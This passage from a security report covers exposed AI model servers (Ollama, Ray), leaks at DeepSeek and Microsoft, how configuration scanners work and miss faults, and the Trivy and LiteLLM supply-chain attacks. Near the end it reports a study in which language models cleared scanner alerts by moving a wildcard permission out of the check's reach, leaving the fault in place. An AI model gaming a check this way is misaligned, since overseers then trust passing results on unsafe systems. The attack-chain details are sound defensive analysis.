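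Hou and colleagues counted services, not machines, and one machine can offer many services. They found 6,206 services under a single domain name on only two addresses, and attribute this to ready-made hosting templates. Cyera's figure of 300,000 is the newest and largest, but the advisory gives no method for it, so it is a weaker basis for planning than the smaller counts.

Marr found that 31% of the servers he queried answered without a login, compared this with 18% in Cisco's study, and concluded that the share is rising. The two percentages cannot show a rise because they have different denominators. Cisco's 18% is the share of servers with a working model, and Cisco reports that the other 80% were also reachable without a login but had no model running. Marr sent his greeting only to servers that listed a model. His 31% may even understate how many of them lacked a login, because a server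 that lists its models without a login has already answered one request, and a slow or overloaded machine might fail to answer the second.

### Reachable, unprotected, valuable

Hou and colleagues sampled 384 Ollama services, and 309 of them (80%) answered at least one request without a login. The margin of error is about four percentage points. Only 2 of 381 services running Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often put in front of Ollama, answered without a login, as did only 10 of 362 running vLLM, an inference server built for speed.

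Scaling each of the 13 samples up to its full population gives about 133,000 services that would accept requests without a login, of which roughly 125,000 are Ollama. The headline figure of 320,102 is more than twice the number of services likely to be unprotected. Marr's scan likewise found only 24 open servers among more than 12,000 running Open WebUI. The large gap between products suggests that developers' defaults matter more than how careful users are.

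In the sample, 75% of Ollama services listed their models and 57% responded to requests for text, but only 28% responded on the path for deleting a model and 2% on the path that gives the version number. Hou and colleagues interpret the low figures as partial hardening. However, Ollama has no built-in access controls, so a server that lists its models should normally give its version too. Some owners may have put a proxy in front that blocks certain paths, or the servers may have been unable to process some of the test requests. Because the researchers sent only harmless, read-only requests, the 28% figure shows that something answered on the deletion path but does not prove that a stranger could have deleted models.

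An unprotected server may hold little worth stealing. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* found that 8% to 12% of a sample of 254 servers in the European Union had a model loaded and in use when queried. The most common models were small ones anyone can download, so a thief gains nothing by copying them. Other servers are more valuable. LeakIX found models that companies had fine-tuned, and SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 capable hosts that were online 87% of the time.

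It is also hard to know whose servers these are. LeakIX argues that they are cloud deployments rather than hobby machines, but the four hosting companies it names account for only a third of its servers (4,097 of 12,269). SentinelLABS found 32% on large cloud providers and another 32% on home or telecom networks. A security team that finds an open server on a home connection may have nobody to contact, whereas a cloud provider can contact its customer or switch off the machine.

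### Strangers at work

Decoy servers, called honeypots, record what visitors do and so show who looks for open model servers. GreyNoise, a security company, recorded 91,403 sessions on its Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. It thinks one group of visitors were probably security researchers or bounty hunters. The other group used two IP addresses and produced 80,469 sessions, 88% of the total, in eleven days starting on 28 December.

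These visitors tried more than 73 model names from all the large developers and sent questions such as how many states the United States has. GreyNoise believes they were looking for badly configured proxies that would pass requests on to paid commercial models, and chose questions too ordinary to raise an alarm. Marr found such proxies on open Ollama servers, where 518 models were really connections to paid services from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anyone who uses one of these connections spends the owner's money, even if the server itself is worth very little.

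Some people sell this access. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a chain in which automated scanners find open AI services, a second system tests whether they work and how good their answers are, and a marketplace sells access to more than 30 model providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. The tests usually came two to eight hours after public scanning activity. Cohen and Fogel, who work for the security company Pillar, recorded 35,000 sessions on their decoys in December 2025 and January 2026.

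One of GreyNoise's two addresses is in the range that Cohen and Fogel attribute to the marketplace, so adding the two studies' totals may count some visitors twice. Both companies call every session an attack, although many consisted of a single "hi". The decoys are good evidence that people search for open servers systematically and quickly, but they cannot show how many real owners lost money. Cohen and Fogel don't say how many servers the marketplace resold access to.

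A login would have stopped this use of open servers, because the visitors were choosing servers that didn't require one. The owner can add a login by placing an authenticating proxy in front of Ollama. An owner who needs the model on only one machine can keep the default address.

### The 2026 memory leak

Ollama does not save messages, so Marr thought that open Ollama servers posed no immediate risk to stored conversations. However, a flaw that Cyera disclosed on 5 May 2026 could leak messages from memory. When Ollama processed a specially made model file, it could read past the end of the memory set aside for the file. The data it picked up could include other people's questions, the instructions given to a model, and API keys held by the running program. An attacker could exploit the flaw without logging in, and it has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10.

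*Ollama Vulnerability* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that the flaw affects versions before 0.17.1. The developers released that version on 25 February, 69 days before the disclosure, according to *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026). Owners who installed updates routinely were safe by the time the flaw became public, but those who waited for a warning left their servers vulnerable for those 69 days. Cyera advises owners of servers that were open to the internet to assume they were compromised and replace every key they held.

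LeakIX had warned of this in February, arguing that without a login, anyone on the internet can try to exploit any future flaw in Ollama. About 1,000 of the servers it found still ran versions with an older flaw, from 2024, that lets an attacker take over the machine. An authenticating proxy would have kept outsiders from reaching either flaw, but only updating Ollama protects against someone with a valid login.

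### Ollama's missing login

Users have asked for a login to Ollama since October 2023, and LeakIX lists the requests and the refusals. In September 2024 a contributor submitted working code for password protection. Ollama's founder turned it down, suggesting "a proxy in front of Ollama for the time being". He later explained that organisations authenticate users in different ways and that existing proxies can handle all of them. Another member of the project described Ollama as an engine for running models, to which outside projects add other functions.

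The argument has some merit for large companies, which already have a sign-on service and would gain little from a separate password for each model server. A proxy also gives them one place to keep logs and set limits. But someone who changes one setting to reach a model from a laptop is unlikely to install and configure a proxy too, and judging by the counts of open servers, many people do not.

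LeakIX points to a precedent in the databases Redis, MongoDB and Elasticsearch, which once shipped without a required login because their developers expected them to run on trusted networks. In January 2017 attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransom. All three projects have changed their defaults. Since 2016 Redis has refused outside connections unless the owner explicitly configures them, a change that did not force a password on everyone. Ollama could adopt a similar default and leave full authentication to proxies.

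### Ray's open job queue

Ray divides a computing task among a group of machines, called a cluster. The company Anyscale maintains Ray and lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among its users. Developers submit jobs through a web dashboard, and a job may contain any code, including commands to the operating system. For years Ray did not require a login, so anyone who could reach the dashboard could run programs on the cluster.

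Anyscale intended this. Ray's documentation states that "security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster". In NIST's terms, the whole cluster is one implicit trust zone, and the surrounding network has to provide the policy enforcement point. Oligo Security, a company that monitors running software, found that Ray's installation guide for Kubernetes, a common system for managing clusters, nevertheless encouraged users to open the dashboard on every network address. An operator who followed the guide could therefore expose the dashboard without the outside protection Ray requires.

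In late 2023 three groups of security researchers reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four. The fifth was the missing check on jobs, which entered the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software flaws, as CVE-2023-48022 on 28 November. Two days later Anyscale called it a design decision, arguing that Ray's purpose is to run code and that its security boundary lies outside the cluster. According to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, Anyscale also saw some value in a login as an extra layer and planned to add one in a later release. The CVE entry was marked "disputed", a label that doesn't indicate which side is right.

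### Two campaigns against Ray

Attackers had already found the open dashboards. Oligo reported in March 2024 that the earliest malicious command it could find on a Ray cluster dated from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the CVE entry. It had identified hundreds of compromised clusters, most of them mining cryptocurrency for the intruders. The clusters also exposed database passwords, keys to cloud accounts, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Some exposed Hugging Face tokens would have let an intruder replace models that other people download.

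Oligo estimated that the machines attackers might have taken over had almost a billion dollars' worth of computing power, based on cloud rental prices. This is not an estimate of losses.

Different attackers ran the second campaign. Lumelsky and Elbaz, who discovered it for Oligo in early November 2025, think it may have begun in September 2024 (*ShadowRay 2.0*, 2025). The attackers used Ray's own scheduler to start their program on every machine in a cluster. This was lateral movement, but it needed no further break-in because starting programs across the cluster is the scheduler's normal job. The program used about 60% of the processors so that the owners would be less likely to notice, and the attackers used captured clusters to search the internet for more open dashboards.

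One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. A server elsewhere gave access to 240 gigabytes of a company's source code, models and datasets. GitLab removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and by 10 November they were distributing the program through GitHub. GitHub removed their account there on 17 November, and they opened another within two hours. The programme for a June 2026 conference run by OWASP (2026), a software security non-profit, included a talk that described the campaign as still active and growing.

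The number of exposed Ray servers is even less certain than the number for Ollama. Oligo reported thousands in March 2024, but Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 affected hosts on 28 March. Hou and colleagues found 365 services in April 2025, but they searched for Ray Serve, which handles requests to models and uses a different port from the dashboard. Lumelsky and Elbaz give more than 230,000 servers in one passage and more than 200,000 in another, and note that some are honeypots and only a portion are confirmed as vulnerable or compromised. The OWASP talk repeats the 230,000 figure without measuring it again. The details from captured clusters are much stronger evidence than any of these totals.

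A firewall rule blocking access to the dashboard from the internet would have kept both campaigns out, but an intruder already inside the company's network could still have submitted jobs as easily as any employee.

### Anyscale's reply and an optional token

Anyscale answered Oligo's first report on 27 March 2024. The company described the affected clusters as misconfigured, noted that the clusters it hosted already required authentication, and released a tool that let owners check whether their clusters were exposed. Ray itself still had no login. According to Oligo, Anyscale agreed that a login was overdue but thought it would be complex to add and likely to break existing systems.

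Ray added token authentication in version 2.52.0. When it is enabled, every request to the cluster's control services must carry the same secret token, according to Ray's documentation page *Token Authentication*. The feature is disabled by default, so the operator has to turn it on. Documentation for a development version instead explains how to opt out, which suggests that the developers intend to make token authentication the default.

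The token keeps out anyone without it, including an intruder on the internal network. It falls well short of least privilege, because everyone on the cluster shares it and Ray does not control what individual developers may do there. A stolen token gives access to everything. Ray's developers still tell operators to isolate the network and treat the token as an additional layer.

### How scanners missed a known exposure

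Oligo found that many vulnerability scanners skipped disputed entries, and in March 2024 Google's OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, did not contain the Ray entry. A company could therefore have scanned its systems every day and received clean reports while its Ray dashboard was open.

OSV now includes *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), an advisory that GitHub reviewed on 30 September 2025, 22 months after its publication. The entry also shows that a database of software versions is poorly suited to recording a missing login. It lists Ray as affected up to version 2.49.2, but Ray added the token only in 2.52.0. A scanner that relies on this range would clear the versions in between, which have no login, and would flag an older version even if a firewall protected it properly.

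Some scanners have rules that test a running service over the network. These rules can find an open dashboard whatever its version, but someone has to write them first. Tenable's *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024) documents one for its widely used Nessus scanner. Tenable published it on 19 April 2024, 143 days after the CVE entry and more than seven months after the first known attack.

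A dedicated rule for Ollama took longer to arrive. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* dates Tenable's rule for unauthenticated access to Ollama to March 2026, almost two and a half years after users first asked for a login and six months after Cisco's study. Before then, a security team that relied on a dedicated Nessus rule would have had no warning about Ollama. Tenable gave the problem the maximum score of 10, although Ollama's developers consider the behaviour intended.

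Lumelsky and Elbaz go further and argue that tools for finding misconfigurations cannot detect the attacks on Ray, because Anyscale does not regard the behaviour as a bug. Their employer sells a different kind of tool, which watches programs as they run, and their argument holds only for scanners that depend on the CVE catalogue. A scanner can instead check that no service accepts jobs from the internet without a login, whether or not Ray is flawed. Anyscale's own checking tool takes this approach, testing whether a cluster's ports are open to outsiders.

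## DeepSeek's open database and how configuration scanners work

In January 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek without logging in. That same week, DeepSeek's assistant overtook ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store. DeepSeek's mistake was similar to that of the owners of the open Ollama and Ray servers, although they were using somebody else's software and DeepSeek develops its own models.

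### A million log entries without a login

Wiz found DeepSeek's open database within minutes, working from the outside with no special access. It listed DeepSeek's public web addresses and found about 30 subdomains, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot's interface, a status page and documentation. It then looked beyond the two ports that websites normally use and found two more open. Both led to ClickHouse, an open-source database that companies often use to store and search logs. The Stack credits the discovery to the Wiz researcher Gal Nagli, whose report appeared on 29 January.

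The database accepted queries through a web page without a password. One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They included users' chats in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services. A visitor had full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server. Wiz did not test this and only ran queries to find out what the database contained.

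Wiz was unsure whom to tell, so it wrote to every email address and LinkedIn profile it could connect with DeepSeek, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*. Nobody answered, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour. Satter's Reuters report, *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says*, quotes Wiz's chief technology officer as saying it took less than an hour. He also believed that others had found the database, because it was so easy to find. Wiz offers no evidence that anyone had, and does not say how long the database had been open. The first log entry is dated 23 days before Wiz's report, but this does not show when the database became exposed.

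A password, a firewall rule or a private network address would each have kept strangers out. A scanner rule that flags services open to the internet without a login would have caught the fault, if the scanner's list of machines had included the database.

### Microsoft's storage link

In 2023 Wiz reported a leak that would have been harder for a scanner to detect. Microsoft's AI researchers had posted a link on GitHub for downloading image recognition models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. As Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains, the link contained a shared access signature token, which gives anyone who has the link access to stored files. Whoever creates a token chooses which files it covers, what the holder may do with them and when it expires. This one covered the whole storage account, allowed full control and, after a renewal in October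 2021, was valid until 2051.

Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. The link had been on GitHub since July 2020. Wiz reported it on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. Microsoft (2023) concluded that the link had exposed no customer data.

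Full control was dangerous because other people were downloading the models, and the files were in a format that can run code when a program loads it. An attacker could have replaced a model with a malicious copy, though neither company reports that anyone did. Trend Micro, another security company, found other Microsoft links in 2023 that gave too much access and could have let attackers replace releases of PC Manager, a Microsoft program for Windows.

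Anyone who connected to DeepSeek's database could discover the fault. A check of the settings on Microsoft's storage account would have correctly shown that the account was private. The problem was the token, which a user's browser creates by signing it with the account's key. Azure doesn't log the token's creation or keep a record of the token, so a scanner that uses Azure to list everything in the account will not find it.

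A scanner can still check whether the account permits the tokens used in such links, whether it logs their use, and who can read the signing key. The logs cost extra and record a token only when someone uses it. Another kind of scanner searches published code for secrets. It can read a link's permissions and expiry date from the link itself, but it will miss a link that an employee sent by email.

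The owner can cancel a link of this type only by replacing the account key, which also disables every other link signed with it. Microsoft recommends an expiry time of an hour or less, but that would not suit a permanent download page. Wiz's suggestion to keep shared files in a separate storage account is more useful here. The link would then have exposed only the models, although an attacker with full control could still have altered them.

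### How a scanner works

Configuration scanners differ in what they can read, but they generally follow the same steps:

1. The scanner makes an inventory of the machines, databases, storage accounts and permissions in an organisation's cloud account, usually through a login that can read but not change them. A forgotten test server at another provider will not be on the list.
2. It collects the settings of each item, either from the cloud provider or from files that describe the system. *Compared to What?* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written configuration files, warns that scanner output degrades silently if the scanner cannot parse a file. A report without faults may mean that the scanner never read the file properly.
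3. It compares the settings with rules, many of which come from published guidelines. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) describes how the scanner Checkov turns the Center for Internet Security's recommendations for Amazon's cloud into numbered checks, which each resource passes or fails.
4. It ranks the failures. A good ranking considers what is at stake as well as which rule failed, because an open database full of customers' chats is more urgent than one with test data.
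5. It alerts somebody or blocks the change. Blocking prevents the harm, but a false alarm then holds up legitimate work, so it suits only rules that rarely misfire.
6. It repeats the scan to detect drift, the gradual departure of a system from its approved settings. For example, an engineer may open a port during an outage and forget to close it.

The third step works only if somebody has written the rule, which took months for Ray and years for Ollama. A scanner also needs to read nearly every part of a system, which makes it an attractive target, as the attack on the scanner Trivy showed.

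### Before release and after

Developers describe much of a modern deployment in text files. Kubernetes files describe the programs a cluster should run, and Terraform files describe cloud resources such as networks and storage accounts. A scanner can read these files when a developer submits a change and reject a bad setting before it takes effect. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied, 2026) cites an industry estimate that a fix costs $25 during development and up to $15,900 in production. The upper figure may not be typical, but an early fix should still be cheaper because nobody has to interrupt a running service or find out whether an intruder has already exploited the fault.

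A file scan cannot detect a change made by hand afterwards, or a resource that nobody described in a file. *KubeFence* (2025) points out that it also gives no protection against malicious requests to the running system. A scan of the running cluster or cloud account covers changes made by hand because it reads the current settings, but it can find a fault only once the fault is live. With one scan a day, a dangerous setting can stay live for up to 24 hours before the first alert, and Wiz needed only minutes to find DeepSeek's database.

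Kubernetes also allows a check between the two. An admission controller examines each request to create or change something in the cluster and can refuse it. *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners* (Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues, 2026) lists two scanners, Polaris and Kubescape, that can work this way as well as on files. The same rules then apply even if a developer skips the file scan.

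A scan of configuration files could have caught DeepSeek's open database only if DeepSeek had described the database in one of those files. A scan of the running account would have needed only permission to read the account's settings. Neither type of scan would have found Microsoft's link.

### An inference server with five faults

Suppose the insurance company from the earlier example describes its inference server to Kubernetes in this file. The key is a placeholder.

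```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: claims-model
  labels:
    app: claims-model
spec:
  containers:
  - name: inference-server
    image: registry.example/inference-server:1.4
    ports:
    - containerPort: 8000
    securityContext:
      runAsUser: 0
    env:
    - name: STORAGE_KEY
      value: placeholder-not-a-real-key
---
apiVersion: v1
kind: Service
metadata:
  name: claims-model
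spec:
  type: LoadBalancer
  selector:
    app: claims-model
  ports:
  - port: 80
    targetPort: 8000
```

The first part starts the program, and the second gives it a network address. Rules can detect four faults:

| Fault | Where it is | Rule that detects it | Safer setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public address | `type: LoadBalancer` | An internal service must not request an outside address | `type: ClusterIP`, which other programs can reach only inside the cluster |
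| Root user | `runAsUser: 0` | A container must not run as user 0 | `runAsNonRoot: true` and a different user number |
| Secret in plain text | The value of `STORAGE_KEY` | A variable whose name suggests a secret must not contain the value itself | A reference to a secret store |
| Unrestricted outgoing traffic | No line: the network policy is missing | Every program needs a policy that limits its outgoing connections | A policy that lists the permitted destinations |

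The line that requests a public address would be correct for a public website, so the rule has to distinguish internal services from public ones to avoid false alarms.

Running a container as root, the account with the most rights, lets an intruder who is already inside do more damage, though it does not let anyone in. *IntelliSA* (2026), which describes a scanner of the same name, calls such patterns "security smells", signs of a possible weakness that do not show how anyone could exploit it.

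An external secret store fixes the third fault by keeping the key out of the file. Ghorab and colleagues recommend either such a store or base64 encoding for values like this key, but base64 only writes the value in different characters, and anyone who can read the file can reverse it.

The fourth fault is a missing network policy. *Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kubernetes allows all traffic by default, so the server can send data anywhere until someone adds a policy to restrict it. That policy may be in a different file, so the scanner has to read all the deployment's files together to confirm that it is missing. A rule that checks only whether a policy exists would pass one that permits every destination.

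No rule will find the fifth fault in this file. When the server program starts, it opens a second port that lets an administrator load a different model without logging in. The file lists only port 8000, but that list is just documentation. Kubernetes does not close unlisted ports, so any other program in the cluster can connect to the second one.

Bufalino and colleagues ran 287 open-source applications and found 188 cases of open ports missing from their configuration files. None of the eleven existing tools they compared found this fault, and six of them cannot because they read only files. The researchers' own tool found it by starting each application and comparing its open ports with the listed ones. One of the applications, Concourse, which automates software builds, left its control connections open to every program in the cluster. The researchers used these connections to run containers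 of their choice.

The insurer can protect the second port without knowing it exists by adding a network policy that lets only the model gateway connect, and only on port 8000. It should also test the policy, because Bufalino and colleagues found misconfigured ports that stayed reachable after they switched on the policies supplied with the applications.

### Faults that scanners miss

Krieger and colleagues ran ten scanners with their default settings on 241 Kubernetes files, each with one deliberate fault. The files covered 79 recommendations, most of them from published guidelines.

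| Scanner | Built-in rules | Recommendations covered | Container security, of 33 | Secrets, of 2 | Network, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KICS | 142 | 54% | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Trivy | 169 | 53% | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Polaris | 44 | 52% | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| Kubescape | 262 | 43% | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Checkov | 113 | 38% | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Terrascan | 35 | 32% | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| KubeLinter | 63 | 30% | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Snyk | 45 | 28% | 15 | 0 | 0 |
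| kube-score | 39 | 25% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| Kubesec | 22 | 24% | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Even the best scanner missed almost half the recommendations, although detecting any of several versions of a fault was enough to count as covering the recommendation. The number of rules is a poor guide to quality, since Kubescape has six times as many as Polaris but covered fewer recommendations. Six of the ten scanners detected an exposed secret and four detected at least one network fault, so several would probably miss the insurer's third and fourth faults.

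The results also depend on how researchers test and score the scanners. Bufalino and colleagues credit Checkov with detecting missing network policies, while Krieger and colleagues give it credit for none of the five network recommendations. The two teams used different test files, and Krieger's team accepted an alert only if it pointed to the right place in the file.

Scanners disagree about real files too. Ghorab and Saied (2026), in *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing*, ran three of them on 2,097 files from a public collection of Kubernetes packages. The scanner kube-score reported 1,082 faults, Snyk 1,058 and Datree 611. After removing duplicates by hand, the researchers counted 1,686 distinct faults, so no tool reported more than 64% of them. That share is approximate because the published numbers are inconsistent. For network policies, kube-score alone reported 216 faults, but the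 combined total is 197. The researchers also did not verify that each alert was correct, so the 1,686 may include false alarms.

The scanners also disagree about which faults are urgent. Krieger and colleagues converted the scanners' ratings to a common scale from 0 to 10. For a container that can write to its own system files, Kubesec's rating was 0.1 and kube-score's was 9.5. The highest and lowest ratings were at least five points apart for 20 of the 61 recommendations that any scanner rated. A team that fixes the highest-rated faults first could therefore start with very different ones depending on which scanner it uses.

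*Configuration Defects in Kubernetes* (Zhang, Paul and colleagues, 2025) examined 719 defects that developers had found and fixed in 185 open-source projects, and tested eight tools on the 2,260 files involved. Seven of the 15 kinds of defect were not covered by any tool. The best average precision (the share of alerts that are correct) was 28%, and the best average recall (the share of defects that a tool detects) was about 1%.

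Those figures overstate the security problem. Many of the defects cause crashes but do not help an intruder. The researchers also counted every alert outside their list of known defects as false, although some may have been real faults that nobody had reported. But the low recall does show that these tools catch few of the mistakes developers end up fixing. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own tool for two of the neglected kinds of defect and reported 44 cases to the affected projects, whose developers confirmed 26.

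### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a company has 10,000 settings, and 50 of them are dangerous. Its scanner detects 90% of the dangerous settings and raises a false alarm on 2% of the safe ones.

- True alerts: 50 × 0.90 = 45
- False alerts: 9,950 × 0.02 = 199
- Share of alerts that are real: 45 ÷ (45 + 199) = 18%

The scanner correctly passes 98% of the safe settings, but more than four in five of its alerts are false because there are 199 safe settings for every dangerous one. If each alert takes ten minutes to investigate, the staff will spend about 41 hours on the alerts, including 33 on false alarms, and will still miss five dangerous settings that the scanner didn't flag.

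Finding all 50 dangerous settings would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 20%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 69%.

Krieger and colleagues advise using several scanners, or adding rules to one, to cover more faults. The extra coverage also brings more false alarms. Suppose the company adds a second scanner with the same error rates, and the two err independently. If staff investigate every alert from either scanner, they catch 49.5 of the 50 faults on average, but they also face 394 false alarms, and only 11% of alerts are real. If they investigate only the alerts that both scanners report, 91% are real, but they miss between nine and ten faults. Real scanners share many rules and blind spots, so a second one would probably change the results less.

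Scanners that check the files developers use to automate work on GitHub show the same trade-off. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) tested several of them. The scanner zizmor found 59% of the weaknesses, but only 23% of its alerts were correct. Another, poutine, found 11% of the weaknesses, and 57% of its alerts were correct.

Microsoft regularly rescans all its public code, and its scanner had detected the storage link. But the finding was labeled a false positive, so the link stayed public. Microsoft says it has fixed the cause but doesn't say whether a person or a program applied the label. If only 18% of alerts are real, a reviewer who dismisses every alert will be right 82% of the time.

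### Scanners built on language models

Ghorab and Saied hoped that language models could recognise faults that no fixed rule covers. They trained four models, including Meta's Llama 3, on Kubernetes files that three ordinary scanners had labelled as faulty or safe. Llama 3 reached 93.5% precision and 94.3% recall on a test with equal numbers of faulty and safe lines. The models did much worse on whole files, where the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 67%.

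The test cannot show that the models find new kinds of fault, because its correct answers came from the existing scanners. If all three scanners missed a fault, the test counted it as safe, and a model that found it lost points. Precision would also be lower in a real system, where faults are rarer. In a test where half the lines are faulty, Llama 3's scores imply a false-alarm rate of about 6.5%. The 10,000 settings above would then produce about 47 true alerts and 650 false ones, so only about 7% of the alerts would be real.

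*IntelliSA* takes a different approach and combines fixed rules with a neural model in a single scanner.

### Repairs that only satisfy the scanner

Developers leave many faults unfixed. Ghorab and colleagues compared early and stable versions of 73 Kubernetes projects. The early versions contained 336 faults. By the stable release, developers had fixed 72 of them (21%), and 21 new faults had appeared. They fixed 55% of the faults in resource limits and health checks, but only 16% of those in access rights. A missing memory limit can crash a program while people are using it, whereas an excessive permission causes no trouble until someone abuses it.

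Language models can make repairs faster. Ghorab and colleagues gave several models 10,000 files with 13,495 faults. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 corrected 44% when given only the faulty file, 90% when also given the type of fault, and 91% with a description as well. The rate rose to 98.6% when a separate program enforced Kubernetes' format rules before and after the model's work. The models also introduced new faults. GPT-5.4 added 392 in the test with descriptions, and 79 remained when the format program was in use.

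A repair counted as correct if the file was valid and the three scanners raised no alert. Since scanners miss many faults, a file can count as correct and still be unsafe. Ghorab and colleagues did not run the repaired files, and they acknowledge that some may not work as before.

Terraform has proved harder. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026), models wrote configuration files, received reports from Checkov and Trivy, and made one revision. The share of Claude Opus 4's files that passed Checkov rose from 8.5% to 20.8%, while GPT-5.4 barely improved. Fixing many of the failures required adding new parts, such as encryption or logging, rather than correcting a single value.

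More rounds of repair do not guarantee a safer file. *Does Fixing Break Security?* points out that earlier studies of repeated repair reported the best result reached so far. That number can never fall, so it hides any round in which a repair made the file worse. A company that releases the last version needs that version's score.

A repair can also clear the alert without removing the danger. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested three older models by asking them to fix one Checkov alert at a time in Terraform files. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model it studied most closely, cleared the alert in 80 of 96 cases. Only ten of the 96 files then passed every Checkov check, but that is a poor measure of the repairs because the researchers had told the models to change nothing else.

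More worryingly, when they reviewed 14 individual repairs to real-world files, they found that ten had silenced the alert without removing the fault. Nine of the ten involved the same check, for a permission that covers every resource. The model had moved the asterisk that stands for "everything" to a part of the file the check did not cover, so the permission was as broad as before.

With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 45% to 88%, and the result mostly reflects a single check. When the researchers supplied missing components so that more files could reach this stage, they reviewed 31 repairs and found none of this kind. Alsaid and colleagues recommend comparing what each account can do before and after a repair, and having a person review any change to powerful permissions.

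## The Trivy compromise and the LiteLLM gateway

In March 2026 attackers tampered with Trivy and KICS, the two scanners with the widest coverage in Krieger and colleagues' comparison. Within five days they had also released malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source model gateway that companies use to reach OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers through one interface. A comment in the malware mentioned TeamPCP, a criminal group known partly for exploiting open Ray dashboards. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's maintainer Aqua Security, treats this attribution as plausible, though the comment could have been planted to mislead investigators.

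### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The attack began in late February when, according to Aqua Security, the attackers exploited a misconfiguration in the GitHub automation that builds and releases Trivy, and stole a privileged token. Trivy's developers disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced their credentials, but they missed some that still worked.

On 19 March the attackers used the remaining credentials to publish a malicious Trivy version, 0.69.4. They also altered trivy-action, a ready-made step that developers add to a build pipeline, the automated process that tests and publishes their software. Developers choose a version of this step by its tag, a name that the project can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code, so a pipeline could run that code without any change to its own files. Aqua Security says it contained the attack in about three hours,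 but according to its own list, the altered step stayed available for about twelve. On 22 March the attackers got back in and published two more malicious versions. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns anyone who downloaded the affected images during a window of more than three days.

The attackers compromised KICS next, on 23 March. KICS is a Checkmarx product, although Aqua Security's statement describes it as Aqua's. Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised* reports that the attackers moved all 35 tags of the KICS GitHub Action, and that the malware used the same encryption key as the Trivy malware. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) found that they had also poisoned all 91 tags of a second Checkmarx action. Checkmarx's *Supply Chain Security Incident Update* (2026) calls the Trivy attack the "likely vector" through which the company lost its credentials.

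LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to scan their code. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, their script installed the newest version of Trivy each time the pipeline ran, without checking that the file was the expected one. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, say they believe the tampered scanner then read the credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

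At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and soon followed it with version 1.82.8. Both versions collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. The second did so whenever any Python program started, even one that did not use LiteLLM. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the attackers also used a stolen GitHub account to close the public report of the attack.

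The link between Trivy and LiteLLM is well supported but partly inferred. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) present it as fact, while Dholakia and Jaff call it their present understanding. It requires LiteLLM's pipeline to have run while Trivy 0.69.4 was available, a window of three hours and 20 minutes by Aqua Security's times. The script makes that timing plausible, and Wiz found that the LiteLLM malware worked like the malware in the earlier attacks.

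### An uncertain number of victims

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were available for about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes and NHS Digital (2026) almost three hours. The longer times fit the download count better. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, so there would have been only 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes even if every installation fetched the newest version. Over PyPI's 152 minutes, 119,000 downloads come to about 780 a minute, or 46% of the usual rate. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations do not specify a version.

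One victim can account for many downloads, because a pipeline may install the same package several times a day. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack reached 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 pipelines. CloudSEK describes these figures as reconstructed exposure that still needs independent verification, according to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026).

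The number for Trivy is even less certain. Aqua Security has no full record of who uses it, and Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026) gives only an unattributed estimate of at least 1,000 business environments. Some of the stolen credentials seem to have reached other criminals. Trend Micro (2026) reports that a ransomware group began naming victims on 15 April, with data said to have been stolen using those credentials.

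### Why attackers want scanners and gateways

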